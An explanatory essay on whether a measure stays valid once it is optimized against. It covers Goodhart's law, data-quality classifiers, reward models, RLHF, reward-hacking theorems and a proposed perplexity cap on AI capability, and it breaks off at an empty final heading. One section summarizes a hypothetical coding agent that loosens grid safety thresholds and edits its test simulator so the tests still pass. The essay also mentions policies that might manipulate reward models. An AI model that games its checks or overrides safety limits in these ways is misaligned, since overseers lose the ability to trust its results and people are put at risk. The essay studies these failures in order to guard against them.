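# Whether a measure stays valid after it has been optimized against

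## What it means for a measure to stay valid

A measure is an observable score that people use in place of something they want but cannot easily observe. Schools use test marks in place of learning. Developers of AI systems use benchmark scores, ratings from trained classifiers, and models of human preference in place of the qualities that make a system good. People usually check such a score on ordinary examples, find that it agrees well enough with what they want, and then start to select, train or pay for whatever scores highest. Whether people can still trust the score after that is an old question in economics and educational testing. Machine learning has made it more urgent, because a computer can search for high scores millions of times.

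A company building a language model might want to select good pages, as a careful reader would judge them, from a million web pages. It cannot pay readers to rate them all, so readers rate a few thousand chosen at random, and engineers train a classifier to predict the ratings. The classifier's predictions closely match readers' ratings on a second random batch. The company then scores all million pages and keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores, the top 1 percent. The question is whether the scores of those 10,000 pages still reflect how a careful reader would judge them.

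The *goal* is what the company wants more of, here good pages. The *measure* is the classifier's score. A page's *error* is the measure minus the goal, so it is positive when the score is too high. The *original distribution* is the ordinary run of pages on which the company built and checked the classifier, before anyone optimized against its score. *Optimization pressure* is how far selection or training has moved the items from the original distribution towards high scores. Researchers often express it as a KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Keeping only the top-scoring share *k* of the items gives a KL divergence of ln(1/*k*), which is 0.7 nats for the top half and 4.6 for the top 1 percent.

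### Why agreement on ordinary pages is not enough

The company checked a correlation, which averages over all the pages in the batch. In a random batch of 1,000, only about ten pages would have passed the filter, so almost all of the evidence concerns pages the company will throw away.

Some invented numbers show how much a high overall correlation can hide. Suppose quality and score each follow a bell curve, are measured in standard deviations from the average, and have a correlation of 0.90. Suppose also that 2,000 of the million pages are machine-made imitations of encyclopedia articles. Readers would rate their quality one standard deviation below average, but the classifier gives each a score of 4. A random batch of 1,000 pages would contain about two of them. Across the whole million, they lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.88, which nobody would notice. But they all pass the filter,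 so they make up a fifth of the pages the company keeps and lower the average quality of those pages from 2.4 to 1.8. If the company tightens the filter to the top 0.2 percent, nearly all the pages it keeps are imitations. The average quality of the kept pages falls to 0.9 below that of the ordinary web, while their average score rises from 3.0 to 4.0.

This example is deliberately a bad case. If the errors had been random noise, spread evenly over good and bad pages, the top pages would be somewhat worse than their scores but still by far the best of the million. A correlation of about 0.9 is possible in both cases.

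### Validity belongs to a use

Psychologists call the underlying problem *construct validity*, where the construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recalls that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the concept in 1955 for attributes that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or, now, "reasoning" in a language model. Before that, according to the short history in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), validity meant correlation, and a test was valid for whatever it predicted. The company's check was of this older kind. Samuel Messick's 1989 work applied validity to the interpretation and use of a test's scores instead of to the test itself, and the professional standards for educational testing now take the same view. On that view, a measure is *valid* for a particular use when its score supports the conclusion people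 draw from it. The same scores from the company's classifier may be valid for estimating the average quality of a random crawl but invalid for picking the top 1 percent.

Messick also named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something outside the construct. The classifier might do both by ignoring factual accuracy and rewarding an encyclopedic tone. On ordinary pages, tone and accuracy may be so closely correlated that neither defect is visible, but a strict filter raises the share of pages that have the tone and are inaccurate.

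Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a rival account on which validity is a property of the instrument rather than of its use, for instance a causal link from the attribute to the score. They treat the two accounts as complementary, with the instrument account concerning what validity is and the use account concerning how to establish it. The use account matters more for someone deciding whether to keep using a score. In their scheme, a score supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions, and one failed assumption can invalidate the whole inference. Their first assumption for benchmarks is that the test data are independent of the models under test. Optimizing against a test undermines this assumption, though they add that some dependence is tolerable and only widens the margin of error.

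### Benchmarks, quality classifiers and reward models

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a *benchmark* as having four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with a portion set aside for evaluation, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. In ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, models assign photographs to 1,000 classes. Whole models compete for high scores, and the pressure comes from a research community. Researchers can exert this pressure without training on the test data. They try variants, keep the ones that score higher, and publish those that beat the record, which others then build on. Many benchmarks enter this process with little support for their validity. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half had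 no reported validation.

A *quality classifier* scores web documents so that developers can keep only the top-scoring share as training data. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual recipe, which differs from the company's. Developers choose a small reference set that they consider good. They turn its documents, and an equal number of ordinary web documents, into lists of numbers, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they score the web and keep the top fraction. If the classifier is ideal, the score of a document *x* is

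$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities of finding *x* in the reference set and on the web. A document therefore scores high by being common in the reference set and rare on the web, and whether that amounts to quality depends on what went into the reference set. For the classifier of DCLM, a public training dataset, the developers used synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations; according to *Gaperon* (2025), it also places the questions of two well-known benchmarks in its top 5 percent.

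Other classifiers start from ratings. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic language model whose developers had another language model grade 100,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then used the grades as the classifier's training data. Developers also differ in how strictly they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports keeping 45 percent of web tokens (word fragments). If that were a plain cut, it would be 0.8 nats of pressure, compared with 4.6 for a filter that keeps the top 1 percent. The goal of one measure can also be another measure. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as predicted usefulness for training, and warns that this is only a proxy for benchmark performance.

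A *reward model* stands in for people's judgement of a chatbot's answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a model to give every answer a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer the annotators will choose. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that they choose answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

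where *r* is the reward. A lead of one point means that annotators should choose A about 73 percent of the time, a lead of three points about 95 percent. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n*. The chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. When *n* is 100, this is much like the company's filter, since one answer in a hundred is kept.

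*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, changes the chatbot itself. In this setting researchers call the chatbot the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. After many rounds the policy may write answers that it would almost never have written at the start. Best-of-n cannot go that far, because it only chooses among answers that the unchanged policy produces. Developers usually add a brake. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it, training maximizes

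$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

that is, the average reward for answers *y* to prompts *x*, minus a penalty for the KL divergence between the current policy π and a reference policy, normally the one from which training began. The constant β sets the price of moving away. The penalty limits the pressure and does nothing to the error. (Wang and colleagues define the gap between goal and measure the other way round, as goal minus measure, which reverses the sign.)

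### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, argued in the mid-1970s that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". One of his examples was achievement tests, which he thought could be valuable under normal teaching but lose that value once the scores become the goal of the teaching. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught undereducated children for pay that depended on the gains in their test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

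Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable statistical relation between broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits, including those that pay interest), incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one reason for lifting direct controls on lending, and the authorities lifted them in 1971. By 1973 the relation had broken down. Goodhart argued that banks, now free to compete, offered much higher interest on deposits, so broad money grew for reasons that had little to do with incomes. Critics blamed loose policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper first given in 1975, Goodhart (1984) concluded more generally that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities rely on it for control.

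The version that most people know came later, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities. In it, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, adapting a line of Keith Hoskin's, wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's wording is much weaker than Strathern's. "Tend to collapse" allows for some regularities to survive, and leaves open how much pressure causes a collapse and how much information remains afterwards. The phrase shouldn't be given too much weight, since Goodhart dropped the "tend to" when he retold the remark years later, but the record fits the weaker claim better. In Britain, the relation for a narrower definition of money stayed stable through the same years. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from Australia's central bank, reports a comparison of developed economies in which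 the monetary aggregate that each country targeted behaved differently from the others. Despite his gloomy examples, Campbell thought that the census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail and remark that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

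### Level, ranking and further gain

Much of the ambiguity goes away once we know what someone wants from the score. They may want its *level* to be accurate, so that it doesn't overstate how good the items are. The score did overstate quality in the company's top 1 percent, where the average score was 3.0 and the average quality was 1.8. This matters whenever a claim rests on the number itself, as when a developer reports that a model classifies 95 percent of images correctly or clears a safety threshold. Reward models have no natural zero, so the corresponding test for them is whether annotators choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the gap in reward predicts.

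Often a user needs to know only whether the item with the higher score is really the better one. A bathroom scale that adds five kilos to everybody still ranks people correctly by weight, even though every reading is wrong. Someone choosing between two models can tolerate that kind of error. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find much stronger evidence for the rankings of models than for their absolute error rates.

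The company faced a different decision when it considered tightening its filter from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It needed to know whether more pressure on the measure would still improve the goal, which is called *further gain*. When the measure still rises while the goal falls, the process has reached *overoptimization*. Inflated scores do not rule out further gain, because scores can be far too high while each tightening of the filter still brings in better pages. A good ranking of the items at hand does not guarantee further gain either. A measure that ranked every reachable item correctly could be pushed without harm, but people check the ranking on the items they have, and more pressure brings in others. Further gain is also possible when the ranking is poor. If the errors are plain noise, the order of two neighbouring pages near the top is almost random, but a tighter filter still raises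 the average quality of the pages it keeps.

The company could have found this out in an afternoon by checking random samples of its top pages. About ten of fifty pages from the top 1 percent would have been imitations, compared with about forty-nine of fifty from the top 0.2 percent.

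## The assumptions behind trusting an optimized measure

Checking fifty of the top pages is easy once the filter has run, but someone still deciding whether to use a score as a target has no optimized items to check. They have to work out what would need to be true for the score to stay valid. Most of the known ways a score can fail involve one of five assumptions being false. It is worth writing down these assumptions for the particular score, goal and method of optimization, with the reason for believing each one.

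- The errors stay small on the items that optimization will reach.
- Items with extreme scores owe them to the goal and not to error.
- Whatever people or algorithms do to raise the score also raises the goal.
- Nobody who can affect the score adapts to it.
- Nothing that people value, and that the score leaves out, gets traded away for a higher score.

The company learned almost nothing about any of these from its correlation of 0.90.

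### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, each of which breaks one of these assumptions. The assumption about trading things away is the only one without its own mechanism.

A *regressional* failure happens because selecting for the measure also selects for error. Suppose a teacher gives thirty pupils a short quiz and awards a prize for the highest mark. The winner is probably good at the subject and probably had some luck, so the same pupil will tend to do a little worse on the next quiz. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus bell-curve noise, and hold that this failure affects every inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four failures because the winner is still the best choice, but that depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if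 extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores.

In an *extremal* failure, high scores lead into a region where the old relation no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so damage predictions based on its readings work well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The relation may be the same everywhere but described too simply, as when people fit a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation may change at some point, as it does with the wind gauge. More data from the ordinary range can reveal a curve but not a break outside that range. The company's trouble with machine-made encyclopedia imitations was an extremal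 failure.

When a system acts over many steps, optimizing a measure with even a small error can produce the wrong behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a final goal that people want and an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. The reward function mistakenly rewards the intermediate state too, at a twentieth of the reward for the goal. The system receives the goal's reward once, and then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The policy with the highest average reward therefore stays at the intermediate state and never reaches the goal. Checking the reward function one state at a time would reveal only a single, modest mistake. Trusting the measure in such systems requires its errors to be small over whole courses of action.

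A *causal* failure happens when the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that the intervention doesn't change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example is a teacher who changes students' marks, so the marks rise although the students have learned nothing.

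An *adversarial* failure requires somebody with other aims who responds to the measure. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful, and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. The objection has some merit, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that adversaries do their damage through the other three mechanisms. The category is still worth listing separately, because an error that somebody is working to enlarge will not stay the size it was when last checked. If publishers learn what the company's filter rewards, the 2,000 imitations may become 200,000 in the next crawl. The policy in training could also become the adversary. Gao and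 colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold once models could.

### Heart drugs and substitute outcomes

The standard case of causal failure comes from medicine. People who have survived a heart attack and have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than survivors without them. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the results for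 two of the drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The drugs reduced the measured number of extra heartbeats, but those beats were largely a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, a risk that counting extra beats does not detect.

Two years earlier the statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), had stated what a valid substitute outcome requires. If *T* is the true outcome, *S* the substitute and *Z* the treatment, then *S* must predict *T*, and

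$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

To trust a substitute outcome, we must assume that once we know it, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to our prediction of the true outcome. In CAST, this meant that the drugs' whole effect on survival had to show up in the count of extra heartbeats. It did not, because patients on the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats but a higher death rate.

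The condition can be applied to AI by letting *Z* stand for whether someone has optimized the item. It then requires that, among answers with the same reward, those from the trained policy are on average as good as those from the policy before training. As in medicine, confirming this requires measuring the true outcome on treated cases at least once. The result also applies only to the treatment tested. A blood test that is a good substitute for survival under one drug may be a poor one under another, and a score that stays valid under filtering may not stay valid under reinforcement learning.

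We should expect that last difference because selection alone cannot break Prentice's condition. When the company discards low-scoring pages, it doesn't change the rest, so pages that score 4 are exactly as good, on average, in the filtered set as in the whole crawl. The same is true of best-of-*n* on any one prompt. Selection can still go wrong because of noise or because some pages were bad all along. But training can also produce a new kind of answer that scores 4 and is worse than the old kind, and a publisher who writes for the filter does the same with pages.

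### What the score leaves out

Beyond these possible failures, some theorists have derived conditions under which an imperfect measure must fail if people optimize for it without limit and never revise it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The machine raises its objective as far as it can. If this process settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it to free resources and use them to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

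Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is that their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers optimize those two. Some invented starting values show what happens:

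| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measure | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 4 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9 | 19.8 |
| Measure at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible total is 20, with all four attributes at 5. Optimizing the incomplete measure raises the service's total nearly to 20 before it does any harm.

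The loss in this example is moderate because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact conditions under which total value must eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, for instance because every attribute has diminishing returns, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how low the omitted attributes can fall, and a judge often knows something about that. For example, leaving safety out of a power station's objective can do more harm than leaving elegant prose out of a filter's criteria.

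The theorem describes where optimization ends, and the paper shows that a limited amount can help. If the measure consists of the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources, and the machine never destroys resources for nothing, then every rise in the measure near the starting point also raises total value. The theorem does not cover a measure that includes everything but gets the weights wrong. A reward model may be close to this case, because it scores the whole answer and may give at least a little weight to most of what people care about. Finally, the theorem assumes that the machine can shift resources between attributes. Reinforcement learning can do something similar with a policy's answers, and so can a research community working towards a benchmark, but a filter over existing pages cannot move a writer's effort from accuracy to tone.

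### Whether an imperfect reward can be safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to find when raising a measure can never lower the goal. They call the two *hackable* if there is any pair of policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{measure}}(\pi) > J_{\text{measure}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

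where *J* is the total reward that a policy earns on average.

Their first example is a cleaning robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each equally. The robot gets one point for cleaning the attic and one for the bedroom, but none for the kitchen. This reward is not hackable, because no choice of rooms earns more points than another while leaving fewer rooms clean. If only the attic earns a point, the reward becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both of the other rooms.

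That applies to a robot that always does the same thing. If the robot may act at random, even the two-point version is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns half a point and cleans half a room on average, while a robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns no points but cleans one room.

The main theorem generalizes this. If policies may randomize freely, a measure and a goal are unhackable only when one of them is constant or when they rank all policies in the same order. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so the measure and the goal each correspond to a direction in a space of behaviours. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and a policy that can randomize freely can make small changes in every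 direction. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already do nearly as well as possible on the measure, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Considering only a finite list of policies does help, because for any goal and almost any such list, there is a non-constant measure that ranks the policies differently from the goal and is still unhackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by excluding lists whose policies' behaviours all lie on one line.) The existence of such a measure is not evidence that the one in use is unhackable. But a guarantee for a short list can be enough for someone who only wants to know whether training left the system worse than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) derives a guarantee that its repaired reward is unhackable on a list of two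 policies, the one that maximizes the repaired reward and the reference policy.

Skalse and colleagues accept that a bad pair of policies can exist, as in the main theorem, without training ever moving from one to the other. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. For example, a policy that solves climate change would have great value but score low on a dishwashing reward, and a robot learning to wash dishes will not stumble on it. The definition also ignores the size of a reversal, so a trivial one counts as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built deliberately imperfect rewards for several environments and then optimized them. The theorem suggests that practically all of these rewards were hackable, but hacking occurred in five of the nine settings.

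The two claims differ in the angle they require between two directions, the one that raises the measure fastest and the one that raises the goal fastest. Ordinary training takes small steps in the first direction. If the angle is greater than zero, some small step would raise the measure and lower the goal, so the pair is hackable. But the step that training actually takes lowers the goal only if the angle is more than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees the goal still rises, but half as fast as it could. The angle can change during training, and overoptimization begins when it passes 90 degrees. Skalse and colleagues' theorem rules out an angle of zero for practically every real measure, but gives no information about when the angle will reach 90 degrees.

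### How much a fixed objective has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for the harsher conclusion that a sufficiently capable system maximizing a fixed objective, defined on outcomes, will tend to cause a catastrophe in circumstances where random behaviour would have been harmless. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, neither of which an incompetent agent could have done.

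Their theorem concerns the amount of information about people's preferences that the objective must contain. For the expected result to stay above a safety threshold *V*, the objective needs at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(V \,\|\, v\right)$$

bits. Here *v* is roughly the value of a world that a capable system has optimized for an arbitrary objective, and the second factor is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probability *V* and *v*. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome, taking the most attainable one. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to pick out something like 1/*p* safe outcomes, in case the better ones turn out to be impossible.

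How demanding the bound is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a *v* of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a million, it comes to about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons would be needed, which is laborious but feasible. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. In the coding example, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify, and the objective might need to cover millions or billions of these outcomes. No dataset could supply that much information. But these magnitudes are guesses, and the theorem's practical importance depends on them.

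The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns anything about its environment, that the agent then maximizes it perfectly, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The last premise is the hardest to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout can be expected to dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and *p* is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this changes little, but they assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, which seems wrong for broad groups. If the group is "the grid works and nobody has touched the simulator", a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it, so *p* would be close to 1 and most of the amplification would disappear.

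The same paper contains a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law, which applies when there is a penalty for moving away from uninformed behaviour, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some objective within that limit does better than uninformed behaviour when optimized to some limited degree. The paper leaves open what happens with systems that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, as they do with most AI models in use, and with objectives that people keep updating.

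These theorems give good reason not to optimize a fixed, imperfect measure without limit. None of them specifies how much optimization is too much, and in two of the three papers limited optimization helps. Anyone judging a measure should therefore record, alongside the five assumptions, how much optimization pressure it will face and whether anyone can change it during the process.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

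In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Companies measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and before any later training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has computed it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The company uses the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations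 the model is choosing between, and it fell from 2.7 to 2.1 if the logarithm is the natural one.

Under the proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The proposal uses loss to measure how capable a model is. The pressure on this measure would be unusual, because a company near the limit would want its model to be as capable as possible while the loss stays on the permitted side.

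Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Both men work for companies that the limit would bind, so examining the assumptions is better than weighing their authority.

Random error is a minor concern. The loss is averaged over a large body of code, so it is precise enough that a model will not fall above or below the limit by chance.

We have much less reason to think the errors stay small once the measure is optimized against. OpenAI observed the relation between loss and capability in models it built when it had no reason to keep the loss high. Under a limit, companies would have that reason and would build different models. The Rupture Brief reports, from Kaplan's figures, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference in capability arose after pretraining.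 Prentice's condition requires that later training make no difference to capability once we know the loss, but for these two models it did.

The same pair is evidence against the causal assumption, since keeping the loss fixed did not keep capability fixed. It also suggests that companies would trade pretraining for reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to do this if they agree to cap pretraining alone, and he thinks reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path. As with the recommender service, effort would move to where the measure does not count it, in this case leaving capability itself, and possibly risk, uncounted.

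The last assumption is that nobody adapts. Each company would compute the loss on its own private code, so the scales would not be comparable, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to choose code that is harder to predict. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. According to The Rupture Brief, neither the proposal nor a later essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks. Kaplan's post, however, raises the idea of placing evaluators inside the companies.

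Loss may well be a good record of how pretraining has progressed, but four of the five assumptions fail if it is the only limit on capability. OpenAI may not intend it as the only limit, since Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes limits that would rest partly on perplexity. A common test set held by an outside evaluator would make the companies' scores comparable and prevent much of the gaming. The test set would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, so any agreement would also need a measure that companies apply after all training has finished.

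## Estimating how much of a gain is real

When a filter or a training run raises the average score, how much of the rise is real depends on how strongly the process optimized the score and how common very large errors are, particularly among bad items. The correlation that people usually check is of little use for estimating either, but we can put rough numbers on both.

### Putting a number on the pressure

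A filter that keeps the top share *k* of the items exerts, as before, ln(1/*k*) nats of pressure. For best-of-*n* the usual formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Each possible answer has a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of answers that score lower. An answer drawn at random is equally likely to have any rank. The highest-scoring of *n* random answers has rank *u* with density $n u^{n-1}$, since any of the *n* could be the highest and the other *n* − 1 must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the highest-scoring answers, which is $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$. The average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

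Best-of-1,000 therefore comes to 5.9 nats, and the largest experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with *n* = 60,000, comes to 10 nats. Each doubling of *n* adds only about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, is an upper limit. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives each of two answers half the time. However many answers are drawn, selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a divergence of 0.7 nats, while the formula rises without limit. The formula is accurate for long answers, which almost never repeat. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the paper's bound puts the formula's error at *n* = 1,000 below 0.002 nats.

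We can use both formulas to compare a data filter with best-of-*n*. Gao (2021) reports in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that OpenAI's filter for the training data of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, discarded about 98.7 percent of the documents. Keeping 1.3 percent gives at most ln(1/0.013), or 4.3 nats, about the same as best-of-208. The filter stayed below this maximum because it used a random threshold, which let some low-scoring documents through. A document's share of the data grows by the full factor of 1/*k* only if the filter is certain to keep it, and these documents were not certain to be kept.

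Such comparisons are safe between two kinds of selection on the same score, but not between selection and training, because KL divergence includes every change in the distribution, even changes unrelated to the score. A company that kept only the pages whose addresses begin with some rare letter could reach 4.6 nats without optimizing against its classifier at all. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and also needed more before the improvement turned into a decline. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same reward-model score. The researchers concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

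Even a perfect unit of pressure would not show which method is safer, because different methods reach different outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a model with five possible outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the measure overrates two rare, bad outputs, a flexible method that can change all five probabilities first raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as it makes those outputs more likely. A restricted method with one adjustable parameter cannot move that far and ends at 0.60. When the measure instead overrates an output that is already common, the restricted method does exploit the error and ends at 0.04. Within one method and one measure, though, KL divergence is a useful scale for tracking how the true gain changes as the pressure rises.

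### When the errors follow a bell curve

Suppose that the measure is the goal plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An item scores *m*. The goal and the error have the same distribution and together make up *m*, so nothing distinguishes their expected shares and each must be half:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{goal} \mid \text{measure} = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

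If the two spreads differ, the goal's share is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances, which equals the square of the correlation *r* between measure and goal. An item *z* standard deviations above average on the measure is, on average, *rz* standard deviations above average on the goal.

With equal variances, the overall correlation is 0.71. The top 1 percent of items average 2.67 standard deviations on the measure, and multiplying by the correlation gives an average of about 1.9 on the goal. Best-of-1,000 selection picks an item that averages 3.2 standard deviations on the measure and about 2.3 on the goal. With a perfect measure, the gain on the goal would have been the full 3.2. The same rule gave the 2.4 for the company's top 1 percent before anyone added the imitations (0.90 times 2.67).

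Within the top 1 percent, the correlation between measure and goal falls from 0.71 to about 0.30, mostly because the filter has narrowed the range of scores. The standard deviation of the measure drops from 1.41 to 0.44 among the kept items, while that of the goal drops only from 1 to 0.74. The remaining scores vary too little to predict much about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation goes to zero as the filter tightens, though extremely slowly, while the average goal value keeps rising. A weak correlation among the top-scoring items is therefore not evidence that the filter has failed.

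The gain from best-of-*n* grows roughly with the square root of ln *n*, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it only from 2.3 to 3.4. Under the assumptions behind this calculation, the gain never becomes a loss. At least one of those assumptions must therefore be wrong when the goal falls while the measure rises, as happened in the reward-model experiments.

### When very large errors are common

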